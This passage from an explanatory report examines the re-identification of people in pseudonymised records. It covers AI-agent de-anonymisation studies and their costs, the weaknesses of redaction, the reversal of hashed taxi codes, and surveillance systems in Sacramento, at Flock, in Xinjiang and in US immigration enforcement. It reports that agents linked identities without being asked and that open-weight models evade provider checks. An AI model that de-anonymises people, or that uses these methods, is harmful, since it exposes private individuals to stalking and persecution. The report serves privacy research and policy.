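| Lermen and colleagues | Released interview | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 judged right, 2 wrong |
| Lermen and colleagues | Forum posts | 338 users who had linked their own LinkedIn page | 226 right, 25 wrong |
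| Ko and colleagues | Search history | 40 histories rich in places, jobs and interests | 10 confirmed |
| Wen and Li | Synthetic interview | 822 people who had publicised themselves on Reddit | 47% to 48% right for the best five systems |
| Wen and Li | Released interview | All 1,250 | 43 probable matches |

The third column matters more than the fourth. Each high score comes from people the researchers chose because there was something to find. When Wen and Li tried every released interview, they found probable matches for 3.4%. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their forum users were easier than average to identify, since people who link their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide their identity. Results also varied by occupation: averaged over Wen and Li's systems, the agents confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's affiliation and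 publications usually point to one person, whereas a whole cast shares the same film credit.

Part of the success came from memory. Three of Wen and Li's models named 15% to 28% of the 822 people with web search switched off, because they had learned about these people in training. Few residents in a city's files are that well known.

The agents' confidence ratings were often a good guide to which names were correct. In Wen and Li's test, the six strongest systems with web search got 18% to 45% of their proposed names right, but 89% to 97% of those they marked as high confidence, so an attacker could discard the rest.

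### Rewriting the text

Anthropic told Li that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". To test whether stronger editing would protect privacy, Wen and Li took 143 of their synthetic interviews that at least one system had solved, edited them in several ways, and ran 12 systems on each version.

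| Version | Average share of people named |
|---|---|
| Original | 75% |
| Remaining names of places and organisations masked | 62% |
| Masked and paraphrased | 46% |
| Passages that a trained model judged identifying removed | 35% |
| Personal details replaced with false ones | 34% |
| Original, with an instruction to the agent to protect privacy | 22% |

Averages across systems make the defences look stronger than they are, because a serious attacker would use the best system or several at once. After masking, at least one system still named the person in 85% of the interviews. Masking fails because ordinary phrases contain clues, such as a job, a project and a span of years. False details worked much better, but the strongest system still named 57% of the people. Several systems treated the contradictions these details created as transcription errors. False details also make the interviews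 less useful to honest readers.

The privacy instruction did best on average, but it protects people only from users who leave it in place. Even with it, the agent had already retrieved the name in 37% of the replies that withheld one. A company that sells access to a model can refuse such requests, and some products do. But two of Wen and Li's five best systems ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring them. Lermen and colleagues also doubt that providers could detect the attack, since each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

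Rewriting also doesn't protect people from being wrongly matched. When the right person appeared in the search results but the agent chose someone else, it named a specific stranger 82% of the time.

### What an attempt costs

Lermen and colleagues argue that pseudonymous people were safe mainly because of "practical obscurity": a skilled investigator could have identified them, but not cheaply enough to try everyone. An attempt is worth making when

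chance of success × value of a name > cost of the attempt

The Swiss agents cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes per person. Their success rate was 42%, so each correct name cost $5.35. Each of Li's attempts cost under $0.50 and took about four minutes, and each attempt by Lermen and colleagues cost $1 to $4.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long people take, which neither the Swiss team nor Lermen's did, but it tested the reverse task of building a profile from a name and an employer. For each of 30 computer scientists who had consented, experts spent 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct. An agent given the same information found 96 facts in 21 minutes, 93% of them correct. At $40 an hour, 18 minutes of an expert's time costs $12, about five times as much as one attempt in the Swiss study.

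The ability to run many agents at once matters more than the fivefold saving, which would not change much by itself. An expert working full-time would need 150 years to try all million residents of Ana's city at 18 minutes each. A thousand agents running at once would need 12 days and $2.24 million. A large company or a government could afford that, but a jealous colleague could not. Directory websites block heavy automated use, but no one has tested how much that would slow an attack on this scale.

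Most attackers would not try to identify everyone. In Ana's city, 300 tram passengers travel on a dialysis schedule, and 200 of them are patients. If the city's file were as precise as the Swiss traces, trying to identify all 300 would cost $672 and, at the Swiss rates, yield 126 correct names and seven wrong ones. About 84 of the 126 would be patients, and the rest would be cleaners and volunteers whom the attacker would mistake for patients. Falling costs also matter legally, because European rules depend on whether identification is reasonably likely.

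### Fare cards, meters and hospital files

The Swiss result applies most directly to precise location data, such as phone locations sold by data brokers or tracks from hire cars. No one has published a similar test on fare, meter, hospital or camera records, and each would give an agent less information to use.

A fare card shows only the stop, not the building. If 3,000 adults live within walking distance of Mill Lane and 1 in 100 works near the college, 30 people fit both ends of Ana's journey. An agent might do better starting from the college. If the college's website names 40 evening teachers and 1 in 200 of the city's residents lives in Ana's district, on average only about 0.2 of the other 39 would live there, so Ana is probably the only one. The agent would still have to find out where the teachers live, which may not be online.

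An AI agent can search the web for an address or a project title, but no web page lists a meter reading of 0.31 kWh at 06:30, so the name would still have to come from a bill or an account. Anyone with access to the vehicle register can already look up a plate number from camera records.

Tests on health records have not gone as far as finding names. In *PrivMeSA* (2026), a model gathers the details that an AI system passes to outside specialists about a patient, such as age, symptoms and pulse, and counts how many of 205,504 emergency patients match them. A count of ten or fewer signals a risk of re-identification. The records are already pseudonymised, so the test can't show whether anyone could find the patient on the web. Doctors' notes are more like interviews, and masking failed in interviews, so it may fail in notes too. However, Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the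 best models struggled to name people in anonymised court decisions.

Agents may be more useful for matching two city files than for searching the web. Ko and colleagues gave agents 1,000 pseudonymised film-rating histories and a few of one person's ratings, with the dates and scores slightly wrong. With two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right history 79% of the time, against 56% to 60% for software designed for the task. With eight, both were right about 99% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 was right only 53% of the time with two ratings, so the advantage depends on the model.

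The same team's test on places and times used the data most like city records. Each pair of small synthetic tables, one with identified people and one without, had exactly one person in common. When the shared clues were places and times, such as when someone started work or entered a restricted area, GPT-5 found that person in 18 of 20 pairs when asked to. When the request also named a target, it found 13, mostly because it refused more often. Each table had only ten rows, whereas a fare file has hundreds of thousands of cards. An agent that has rich text to compare can still succeed at larger scales. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn pages to forum accounts, success fell only from 68% to 55% as the number of accounts rose from 1,000 to 89,000. That is about two points per doubling, compared with six for Cretu's meter readings. It is unknown where fare records would fall between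 the two.

Ko and colleagues also found that agents linked people when nobody had asked them to. Given the same pairs and an ordinary business question, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 14 of the 20 place-and-time cases, and GPT-5 in five. A city analyst who asks an agent to compare travel data with a staff survey could therefore accidentally receive a named employee's journeys. A privacy instruction does help in this situation, because the analyst has no reason to remove it. Across all the types of clue, the instruction cut Claude 4.5's rate of unrequested identification from 77% to 7%, while the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell only from 97% to 92%.

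## Published datasets that outsiders re-identified

The people whom AI agents named were mostly volunteers or had made themselves easy to find. Outsiders have also identified people in files that public bodies believed were anonymous when they released them. They did this without AI agents, using a voter list, photographs, news stories and tweets. In some releases, outsiders could reverse the codes that had replaced names or licence numbers. In others, people's histories were distinctive enough to identify them, and better codes would not have prevented this.

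### A governor's hospital stay

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission in Massachusetts gave researchers hospital records of state employees. It deleted names and other direct identifiers but left each patient's birth date, sex and postcode. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where the state's governor lived, which included the same three details next to each name. Six people on the list had the governor's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those only the governor lived in his postcode. Sweeney sent his records, including diagnoses and prescriptions, to his office.

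The US health department cited Sweeney's research when it wrote the privacy rules that contain the Safe Harbor standard. The rules took effect in 2003.

Barth-Jones (2012), in *A Critical Re-examination of Health Data Identification Risks*, argues that the re-identification of the governor's health record was far from typical. The governor had collapsed in public, and newspapers had reported his hospital, the date, the tests and the diagnosis. Anyone could have found his record from those facts without a voter list. The voter list covered only about 55% of the city's residents, so another man with the same birth date and postcode might have been missing from it. Barth-Jones estimates a 62% to 66% chance that no such man existed.

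That estimate is too low because it counts all 150 to 175 men of the governor's age in the postcode as possible matches, although the voter list had already ruled out those who were registered. By Barth-Jones's own figures, about 35% of the city's adults were not on the list, which leaves about 61 men and an 85% chance that none of them shared the governor's birthday.

His wider point is stronger. He estimates that a voter list could have singled out at most 29% of the city's residents, and only if they were also in the hospital file. Among the roughly one thousand 20-year-old men in the governor's postcode, only about 6% had a unique birth date. Safe Harbor would have reduced the governor's published details to his year of birth, sex and three-digit postcode, which he shared with 7,299 other people.

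Sweeney draws a different lesson in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*. She says any unique combination of details that appears in both a named and an unnamed file can identify someone, even without age and address. A publicised hospital stay is such a combination, so Barth-Jones's explanation of the case also supports her argument. So do the Australian and Melbourne releases, where outsiders identified people by what they had done and when.

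### New York's taxi trips

In 2014 New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission released records of 173 million taxi trips in response to a freedom of information request. Each record gave the fare and the exact place and time of pick-up and drop-off. The commission had replaced the cab and driver licence numbers with codes made by MD5, a hash function. A hash function always turns the same input into the same code, and there is no formula for turning the code back into the input.

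One driver in New York's taxi data appeared to do an impossible amount of business. The software developer Vijay Pandurangan recognised that driver's code as the MD5 hash of the character "0". He could tell from this that the entry was a data error and that the taxi commission had made all the codes with MD5. New York has only about 3 million possible driver numbers and 19 million possible cab numbers. Pandurangan hashed all 22 million in under two minutes and looked up each code in the list. Decoding the whole file took less than an hour on about ten computers.

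Public records link licence numbers to names, so anyone could work out who drove each trip, what they earned and perhaps where they lived. The data also exposed passengers. According to Gawker's *Public NYC Taxicab Database Lets You See How Celebrities Tip*, people matched timestamped photographs of celebrities' cabs to trips and fares.

The cab numbers made this easier, but Salinger Privacy's *A Lesson in Privacy Risk* (2015) points out that the places and times alone could identify passengers. *Riding with the Stars*, an analysis quoted in *Anyone Interested in Data Anonymization or Differential Privacy Should Read This* (2014), mapped where people went after leaving a strip club between midnight and 6 a.m. Tight clusters of drop-offs suggested where regular customers lived. The analyst didn't confirm any of these addresses, and a cluster outside a block of flats could come from several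 residents.

The commission was still publishing exact coordinates at the end of 2015. *40% of NYC Taxi Trips are Uniquely Identified* (toddwschneider, 2015) calculated that 40% of trips would still be unique if the commission replaced the coordinates with census tracts (small statistical areas) and rounded the pick-up time to the hour. This figure overstates the danger to passengers, because someone who already knows both ends of a trip would learn little more from the trip record. The more serious risk is from someone who saw a passenger get in and wants to know where they went.

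Nobody could withdraw the original taxi file once it was public. Toubiana (2017) explained in *CabAnon* that the French privacy regulator had avoided using the file in its own research because the cab codes could be traced back to identifiers.

### Thirty years of Australian medical bills

In August 2016 Australia's health department published the medical and prescription claims of a random 10% of the population, with medical claims going back to 1984. *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (2018), a report by the federal privacy regulator, the OAIC, lists the department's precautions. The department coded the ID numbers of patients, doctors and other providers, gave only the year of birth and one of four large regions, and removed rare treatments and patients over 100. It also shifted each patient's dates by up to 14 days.

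The provider codes were broken first. The department had published an outline of its method, which used a random number generator started from the provider's own number. Such a generator always gives the same result from the same starting number. Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne guessed which generator the department had used and reversed the codes within about a month. People on Twitter had already discussed the weakness.

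The same team then looked for patients without breaking any code, starting with Teague herself (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017, *Health Data in an Open World*). The file held 17,310 women born in her year. Only 59 of them had children in the same two years as she did, and none matched her children's exact birthdays, even allowing for the shifted dates. She was therefore not in the sample, but the search would have identified her record if she had been.

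The team then searched for politicians, athletes and other people whose childbirths, injuries or operations had been in the news. Their 43 searches produced seven unique matches, each exposing one person's whole claims history. About four of the 43 people should have been in a 10% sample, so some of the seven were probably strangers with similar histories. The researchers thought three or four matches were right. They also described a false match, a man of the right age who had been tested for tuberculosis at the right time. According to national statistics, four such men had been tested in that state.

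Shifting the dates further would not have solved the problem. With shifts of up to 14 days, more than 55,000 women in the file were unique by their year of birth and the dates of their childbirths. With shifts of up to 90 days, more than 9,000 were still unique, and the dates would have been too unreliable for pregnancy research. The team's count allowed each date to be off by a different amount, but the department had moved all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so the gaps between events stayed exact. Someone who knew the exact number of days between two siblings' births could have narrowed the search further.

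The department took the file down on the day it heard about the provider codes, after about 1,500 downloads. It then limited linked claims data to approved research organisations under formal agreements. The OAIC found that the department had unlawfully disclosed information about providers. It found that the department had not unlawfully disclosed information about patients, because identifying a patient took too much effort and the match might belong to someone outside the sample. The government proposed making it a crime to re-identify published government data, but the bill did not pass.

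### Melbourne's fare cards

In July 2018, Public Transport Victoria, which ran the ticketing system for Melbourne and the rest of Victoria, released a fare file for a data science competition. It held 1.8 billion taps from 15.1 million cards over three years. The agency replaced the card numbers with new codes and changed little else. Each row still included the stop or route, the time to the second and the type of card, with separate types for children, police officers and members of parliament. According to the competition's website, entrants could do what they liked with the data.

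In *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague first looked for their own travel cards in the published file. Registered passengers could see six months of their own taps online. One tap time from Rubinstein's account matched 48 cards in the file, and only his card also matched a second.

Next they identified an acquaintance who had once caught the same tram as Culnane after an evening seminar. Four other cards had been scanned at that stop alongside Culnane's. Two were concession cards, which the acquaintance did not hold, and a third had only a handful of trips. The fourth was regularly used to travel to the station near the acquaintance's home, and he confirmed its expiry date. He was not a public figure, and a former partner, or the colleague who saw Ana at Mill Lane, could use the method just as well.

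The third target was a member of the state parliament who tweeted about his train journeys. Only two parliamentary cards had ever been used at the station near his office, one of them only once. All 18 tweets the team checked matched the other card. Three of the tweets would have been enough to identify it among all 15 million cards, even without the card type or exact times.

The agency had considered this kind of attack and dismissed it. Its privacy assessment concluded that an attacker would need "basically a travel diary", according to the state regulator's report, *Disclosure of myki travel information* (OVIC, 2019). The agency completed the assessment in January and never revised it, even after agreeing to release three years of data and add card types.

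After a competitor warned that he had identified a friend in the file, the agency and the state premier's department decided there was no significant risk. The organisers took the file down after the competition, but another competitor had copied it to a blog, where it stayed until January 2019. OVIC found that the agency had unlawfully disclosed personal information and failed to protect it. OVIC ordered new rules for releasing data, a data governance programme and staff training. The agency never accepted that the file contained personal information.

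The state and federal regulators applied similar legal tests but reached different conclusions about whether people were reasonably identifiable. Differences between the files help explain this. The health file covered one person in ten and had altered dates, so a match could always be a coincidence. The fare file held most of the cards in use, with exact times, and an attacker could check a match against many other trips.

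### A priest and a dating app

Companies also trade in location data without publishing it. Guan and colleagues recount how a radical group matched a high-ranking priest's smartphone data with location data from a dating app popular with gay men. The group exposed him as gay, and he resigned. Researchers made most of the matches in the four government releases to show that re-identification was possible, whereas this group wanted to expose someone.

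### What better codes would have fixed

In *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, Schneier (2014) blames New York's failure on the lack of a "salt", a long random string added to each number before hashing. The salt must stay secret, because anyone who has it can still hash every possible number. A simpler method is to give each driver or cab a random code that isn't calculated from the real number.

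OVIC recommends random codes too, but it also accepts a standard, well-tested hash function, which it considers only slightly less secure. As in New York, such a function gives little protection when the numbers are short and there is no secret. Culnane and colleagues never reversed Melbourne's codes, but the 180,000 highest all belonged to cards first used after 1 May 2018, so a code gave a clue to when its owner had started using the card.

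| Release | What random codes would have protected | What they would have left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| New York taxis | Drivers' names and incomes | Passengers' pick-ups and drop-offs |
| Australian claims | Doctors and other providers | Patients with known births or operations |
| Melbourne fares | Clues to a card's age | Passengers with a few known trips |

The Massachusetts match did not use a code, and New York's passengers had none. Their trips were exposed one at a time, by their start and end points. A new random code for every trip would have limited an attacker in Melbourne to the trips they already knew about, but it would also have prevented planners from studying how people's travel changes over time.

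### What case reports can show

These cases prove that outsiders can identify real people in published datasets, sometimes with very little money or skill. Experiments with volunteers or simulated traces can't prove that. The cases are much weaker evidence of how often an attempt would succeed, because most of the people found were public figures whose movements or illnesses were already in the news, and researchers rarely publish searches that find nobody. The Australian team did report its failed searches, but it had chosen people with unusually well-documented lives, so its rate of seven matches in 43 searches can't be applied to ordinary patients.

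Published cases also leave out re-identifications that were kept secret. More than 190 teams worked on the Melbourne file, but only one competitor and one group of academics are known to have warned that people in it could be identified. Nobody knows how many others looked up a neighbour or a former partner and kept quiet.

A company could do the same on a much larger scale. Culnane and colleagues showed how a health insurer might have traced its customers in the Australian file by adding up each patient's payments for the year. Of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a unique total of government benefits. The insurer could have matched the records using codes instead of its customers' names, deleted the government file and then attached its conclusions to the customers. The team argued that the proposed law against re-identification would not have stopped this.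 Files that companies share privately are harder to assess, because outside researchers never get to test them.

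## Systems in use that join city records

Lawsuits, leaks and exposed software have revealed how some authorities combine and search records that outsiders cannot test. Police and immigration officers usually have names to go with their records, so they can skip identifying people, the step at which many of the experiments failed. Most of their errors are wrong inferences, such as concluding that a home using a lot of electricity must hide a cannabis crop.

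| System | Records joined | What officials infer | Who acts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento's electricity lists | Meter readings, names, addresses | Indoor cannabis growing | Police and sheriff's deputies | Court file |
| Flock's OS Investigate | Plate reads, arrests, emergency calls, identity databases | Possible suspects and witnesses | American police forces | Code exposed on login pages |
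| Xinjiang's policing platform | Identity checks, phones, vehicles, electricity use | Who is a threat | Police and local officials | Analysed app, leaked bulletins |
| US immigration enforcement | Health-programme files, plate reads, utility accounts | Where someone lives now | Immigration agents | Lawsuits, leaked user guide |

### Electricity lists in Sacramento

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) is a publicly owned electricity supplier in California. By 2014, police and sheriff's departments were asking it for lists of homes that used unusually large amounts of electricity, which can be a sign of cannabis growing under lamps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group whose lawyers sued to stop the practice, says that SMUD searched the records of all 650,000 customers several times a year and gave police more than 33,000 tips.

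An officer filled in a SMUD form with a few postcodes and a minimum level of use, and a SMUD employee sent back addresses. EFF's *Stipulation Regarding Voluminous Evidence* (2025), which summarises the correspondence in terms the city's lawyers agreed to, shows how loosely this worked. On one form from 2014, the minimum was "7 Kwh or more", which many homes use in a few hours. On a sheriff's form from 2015, it was over 5,000 watts, which a clothes dryer can reach. SMUD's staff presumably read both as thousands of kilowatt-hours a month. In 2017 a SMUD employee asked an officer to resubmit her form and request "all the high users" in her postcodes.

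The threshold for SMUD's lists to police fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 kWh in 2023, according to EFF. These figures are equivalent to steady loads of nearly 10 kW and about 4 kW. SMUD's analysts acknowledged that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain such use, and one admitted using 3,500 kWh the month before. Police had an interest in a lower threshold because it produced longer lists. In 2016 an officer told SMUD that it could go below 5,000 kWh if the list would "still almost guarantee a grow".

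Nobody has published how many growers each threshold caught, so the following figures are invented to illustrate the effect of lowering it. Suppose 1 in 200 of the 650,000 homes grows cannabis. A high threshold that flags 60% of growers and 0.2% of other homes produces about 3,200 tips, of which 60% are right. A lower one that flags 90% of growers and 3% of other homes produces about 22,300 tips, of which 13% are right. The police find more growers but also suspect 15 times as many innocent households.

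SMUD's staff compared totals with a threshold, looked at hourly readings for patterns typical of growing, and crossed many addresses off the lists before sending them. Someone added the note "16+ lights" to one list, apparently an estimate of the number of lamps. SMUD labelled 222 addresses as "growing" on a 2016 list it sent to police, although the label was a guess.

The 33,000 tips cover fewer than 33,000 homes. SMUD listed 403 addresses in one postcode on 27 April 2018 and 369 in the same postcode on 30 May, and many homes were probably on both lists.

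### A man in a wheelchair

Alfonso Nguyen, an immigrant from Vietnam, lives in Sacramento County with his elderly mother. In a statement published by EFF, he describes two visits from sheriff's deputies. On the first, he refused to let them in without a warrant, and one of them pushed his wheelchair aside and searched the house. On the second, deputies accused him of growing marijuana, saying SMUD had reported his home for using too much electricity. One put a hand on his gun and threatened to arrest him. Nguyen says nobody in his home has ever grown marijuana. EFF attributes his high electricity use to a spinal injury.

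SMUD contests parts of this. Its lawyers argue in the *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* that the customer is Nguyen's mother and that the deputies worked for the county, which was not a party to the case. They don't dispute that the deputies found no crop.

EFF also accuses SMUD and the police of targeting Asian residents. The city imposed nearly $100 million in fines on property owners over two years, more than 85% of it on owners of Asian descent. A SMUD analyst called one home suspicious because it was "4k, Asian", and EFF says a police official removed non-Asian names from a list before passing it on for investigation. SMUD replies that nobody has authenticated the text message and that its analyst's emails answered a tip that had already described the suspects as Asian. It adds that it had no control over how police narrowed the lists.

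The share of fines can't settle this dispute, because it would be high if police mainly investigated Asian households and also if most of the large growers were Asian. Comparing how often police found a crop at the homes they visited in each group would help to separate these explanations. One of SMUD's emails suggests that the judgement drew on more than electricity data, because the analyst had looked up a home's occupants in records from the credit agency Experian.

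### The utility's defence

SMUD mainly argued that hourly totals reveal very little. It said that its meters cannot identify a device and that staff could make only "deductive guesses" about what caused a spike. It also said that an expert for the residents had conceded that hourly readings could at most confirm whether anyone was home. It accused the expert of putting the threshold for privacy concerns at half-hourly readings until the residents' lawyers hired him. The Austrian experiments give SMUD little support, since classifiers there inferred household traits almost as well from hourly readings as from 15-minute ones.

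SMUD's lawyers also argued that the readings invade nobody's privacy because police had gone to homes over high electricity use and been wrong about what was happening inside. This argument holds only if an inference must be correct to invade someone's privacy, but Nguyen was harmed by an incorrect one.

SMUD's second argument was that the law left it no choice. California bars public utilities from sharing customers' consumption data, with exceptions that include police requests relating to an "ongoing investigation". SMUD said that officers certified on its form that their requests met this condition, and that a utility had no duty to check. It also argued that customers had agreed to its privacy policy, that the data belonged to SMUD and that the constitution protected its right to report suspected crime.

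SMUD customers who objected could switch to an old-style meter for about $145 plus $14 a month. About 700 had one, while roughly 750,000 smart meters were in use. An old meter would have hidden the hourly pattern of electricity use but not a high total, because SMUD still needs the total for billing.

### The ruling and its limits

In November 2025 a county court judge ruled against SMUD on the privacy law. She held that regular requests for the data of every customer in several postcodes, with no report of a crime, were not an ongoing investigation. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January, bases that finding on the facts that SMUD had drafted the form with the words about an investigation already printed on it and that the requests regularly covered whole postcodes. The judge ordered SMUD to stop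 giving police postcode-wide customer information unless there is an ongoing investigation.

The judge rejected the residents' claim that the searches violated California's constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. SMUD had argued that it was not a police force and that customers could not expect privacy in the amount of electricity they used. EFF says the judge missed the central problem, which is that SMUD searched on behalf of the police.

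The order also does not restrict the police. The City of Sacramento (2025) had argued that the residents could not identify a clear legal duty that it had breached, and the judge denied their claims against the city. SMUD can still analyse its own customers' readings for theft and answer police requests about individual suspects. It had reported only five postcode requests in 2024 and none in the first part of 2025, partly because California had decriminalised marijuana. The practice had therefore almost stopped before the order, which mostly prevents it from resuming.

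SMUD relied on a 2018 ruling by a US federal appeals court about smart meters in Naperville, Illinois. The court held that the city carried out a search when it collected readings every 15 minutes, but that the search was reasonable. However, that conclusion depended on the city using the readings to run its grid, and the judges warned that easier access for the police could change the result.

### Searching for drivers by behaviour

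Flock Safety, the plate-camera company, is building software called OS Investigate that searches many datasets for whatever pattern an officer describes, whereas SMUD's analysts searched one dataset for one crime. WIRED reported on the tool in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, it can connect plate reads with police case files, arrest records, emergency call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. Once it has a plate, it can add the owner's name, address, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts.

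An officer can start from a plate and ask which vehicles were near it, or search by place, period and type of behaviour. WIRED found 19 prompts that look for patterns, 14 of which need no plate, name or physical description. One finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another finds people arrested more than twice in two years, maps their homes and requests a detailed report on three of them. A third looks for possible witnesses by listing the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over the past fortnight. Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people* notes that this search doesn't require an actual crime.

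Very few of the shop search's leads would be correct. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the 400,000 cars in Ana's city visits three shops with cameras nearby in three days, and that ten cars belong to organised shoplifters who all fit this pattern. The tool would return about 4,010 cars, of which about one in 400 would belong to a shoplifter. An officer could narrow the list by adding the times of known thefts. Without such a detail, most of the list would be delivery drivers and people running errands, and because the tool also uses arrest records, it would rank those with a past arrest or conviction at the top.

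WIRED's reporters reconstructed the tool from files that anyone could reach through Flock's login pages. The files contained the prompts, the search forms and the intended steps of an investigation, but not the AI model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, which might block some searches. They are good evidence of what Flock designed the tool to do, but weak evidence of what officers have done with it.

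Flock replied that it is still developing OS Investigate with a small group of police partners, that the tool is separate from its plate-reading product, and that its features may change before a wider release. The company did not dispute the features WIRED described. The separation matters less than it sounds, because the tool searches the plate reads that Flock's cameras collect. A former police officer who reviewed the software for WIRED said it showed that Flock "literally tracks people", despite the company's assurances about its cameras.

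Other evidence suggests that the project is part of a longer plan. 404 Media's *License Plate Reader Company Flock Is Building a Massive People Lookup Tool* draws on leaked slides, messages and meeting audio about using data brokers and breached data to identify people from plate reads. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, wrote in July 2025 that Flock was already using AI to alert police to movements it considered suspicious. Officers also use existing tools to look for people on foot. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found records of at least hundreds of such searches, including one for a "person on skateboard". Some included the target's race or signs of their politics.

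Officers have misused the simpler tools as well. The Washington Post counted at least 50 law enforcement officials who had faced accusations or charges over plate-reader searches, and 46 of the cases involved Flock cameras. Some officers had allegedly stalked former partners. Flock announced new safeguards in August 2026, including a shorter default retention period, but designed them around searches that a person starts.

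### Real-time crime centres

Many American police forces run a real-time crime centre, an office where analysts watch live feeds and search records while officers respond to a call. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* describes Flock's software for these centres, which shows plate reads, video and audio sensor data on one screen. A companion product adds the sound, transcript and location of emergency calls. A police major quoted on Flock's website says that analysts used plate cameras to spot suspects' vehicles entering the city and followed them until officers were in place.

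This is a safer use of joined records than the pattern search because the analysts begin with a reported crime and particular vehicles, and the officers find out within minutes whether they have stopped the right people. But the same screen lets an analyst follow anyone else. A testimonial chosen by the seller can't show how often analysts follow the wrong car.

Flock claims more broadly that its cameras help solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States. The figure comes from a 2024 study by the company's employees, and an academic it cited as overseeing the work later told 404 Media that he had concerns about it. Even a correct count of solved cases in which police used a camera wouldn't show how many they would have solved without it, or how many drivers they stopped by mistake.

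### Flags in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region of north-western China with a large Muslim population, the authorities use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It combines records from checkpoints, phones, vehicles, petrol stations and electricity meters with details that officials collect on home visits. Human Rights Watch, a campaign organisation, obtained the phone app that officials used, reverse-engineered it with a German security company, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

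The app had officials record details such as a person's height, blood type and car colour. It also sent them to investigate people the platform had flagged. Reasons for suspicion included using a phone registered to someone else, avoiding the front door, rarely socialising with neighbours and using too much electricity. In electricity cases, the app showed the official the household's consumption and offered explanations to choose from, such as new appliances or building work. Sacramento's police also had to work out why a household used so much power, but residents could refuse to open the door and later sue.

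The code shows what the designers wanted officials to collect and check. Like Flock's exposed files, it doesn't show how the central system decided whom to flag or how much weight it gave to electricity use. According to a leaked government bulletin, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the government called education and training and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

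China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". The government says that the camps were vocational training centres and that its measures in Xinjiang are a lawful response to terrorism. Human Rights Watch could examine the app but not the platform in use. The app's code shows that officials received flags to investigate, and the bulletin gives the numbers, so the two pieces of evidence support each other.

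### Addresses for immigration agents

Immigration agents in the United States often know whom they are looking for but not where that person lives. Health care, electricity and driver's license records usually contain a current address, which is the most useful part of the file for these agents. If Ana were an immigrant whom the government wanted to deport, agents could look for her at the address on her dialysis claim without inferring anything from the treatment.

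In June 2025 the US health department gave immigration authorities data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A group of states sued, and in August a federal judge in California temporarily barred the department from sharing those states' data for immigration enforcement. In December he changed the order so that, from January 2026, the department could again share basic details of people living in the country unlawfully, such as their dates of birth and the addresses agents need to find them. He continued to block the sharing of medical information and of data about citizens and permanent residents.

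A leaked user guide explains how immigration agents can search such files with ELITE, a tool built by the software company Palantir. According to a January 2026 report by 404 Media, the tool shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each one and scores how likely each address is to be current. The guide lists the health department among the sources of addresses. An immigration officer described the tool in an Oregon court case, which is stronger evidence than the guide alone that agents use it.

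Agents have also obtained records through companies and other police forces. Researchers at Georgetown University's law school estimated in *American Dragnet* (2022) that immigration authorities could locate three in four American adults through utility records obtained from commercial databases. The estimate measures the databases' reach, not the number of people agents found. By the time the report was published, one major source of utility data had agreed to stop selling it.

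Immigration authorities get license plate reads through local police. Flock lets participating police forces search plate reads from across the country, and officers enter a reason for each search, according to the ACLU of San Diego. 404 Media obtained records of these searches and found local officers running them for immigration authorities. A city with no agreement with those authorities could therefore still supply them with its residents' movements through another city's police. The logged reasons are direct evidence of such searches, but the true number is probably higher than the logs show, because an officer can enter a vague reason.

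### When pooled locations become a search

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. Courts long held that police were not conducting a search when they looked at records people had given to a company or watched a car on a public road. Pooled location records combine the two, and judges have had to decide whether a long series of permitted observations can become a search.

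In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that obtaining a week or more of a person's phone location records was a search and generally required a warrant. Investigators had obtained 127 days of records, with 12,898 locations, for a man suspected of robberies. The government argued that the records were too imprecise to reveal much, because they placed him only within a wedge-shaped part of a phone mast's coverage area. The majority replied that police could combine them with other information to work out his movements, and that obtaining records can be a search even if police must draw inferences from them. SMUD said that its readings were nothing like Carpenter's records, but its argument about "deductive guesses" resembles the one the majority rejected.

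In 2021 a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to Baltimore, where the police had hired a company to fly planes over the city during the day and photograph about 90% of it every second. People appeared only as dots, too small to recognise, and the company kept the pictures for 45 days. By eight votes to seven, the judges held that using the pictures was a search, because police could follow a dot to the house where it spent the night, or link it to street camera and plate reader records, and so re-identify the person.

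In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city of Norfolk, Virginia, in a lawsuit two drivers had brought over its network of 176 Flock cameras. The drivers' lawyers found that the network had recorded one driver 526 times in about four months. The judge was bound by the Baltimore decision but found that Norfolk's cameras, which record a car only at fixed points, did not reveal the whole of a driver's movements. He left open whether a denser network would.

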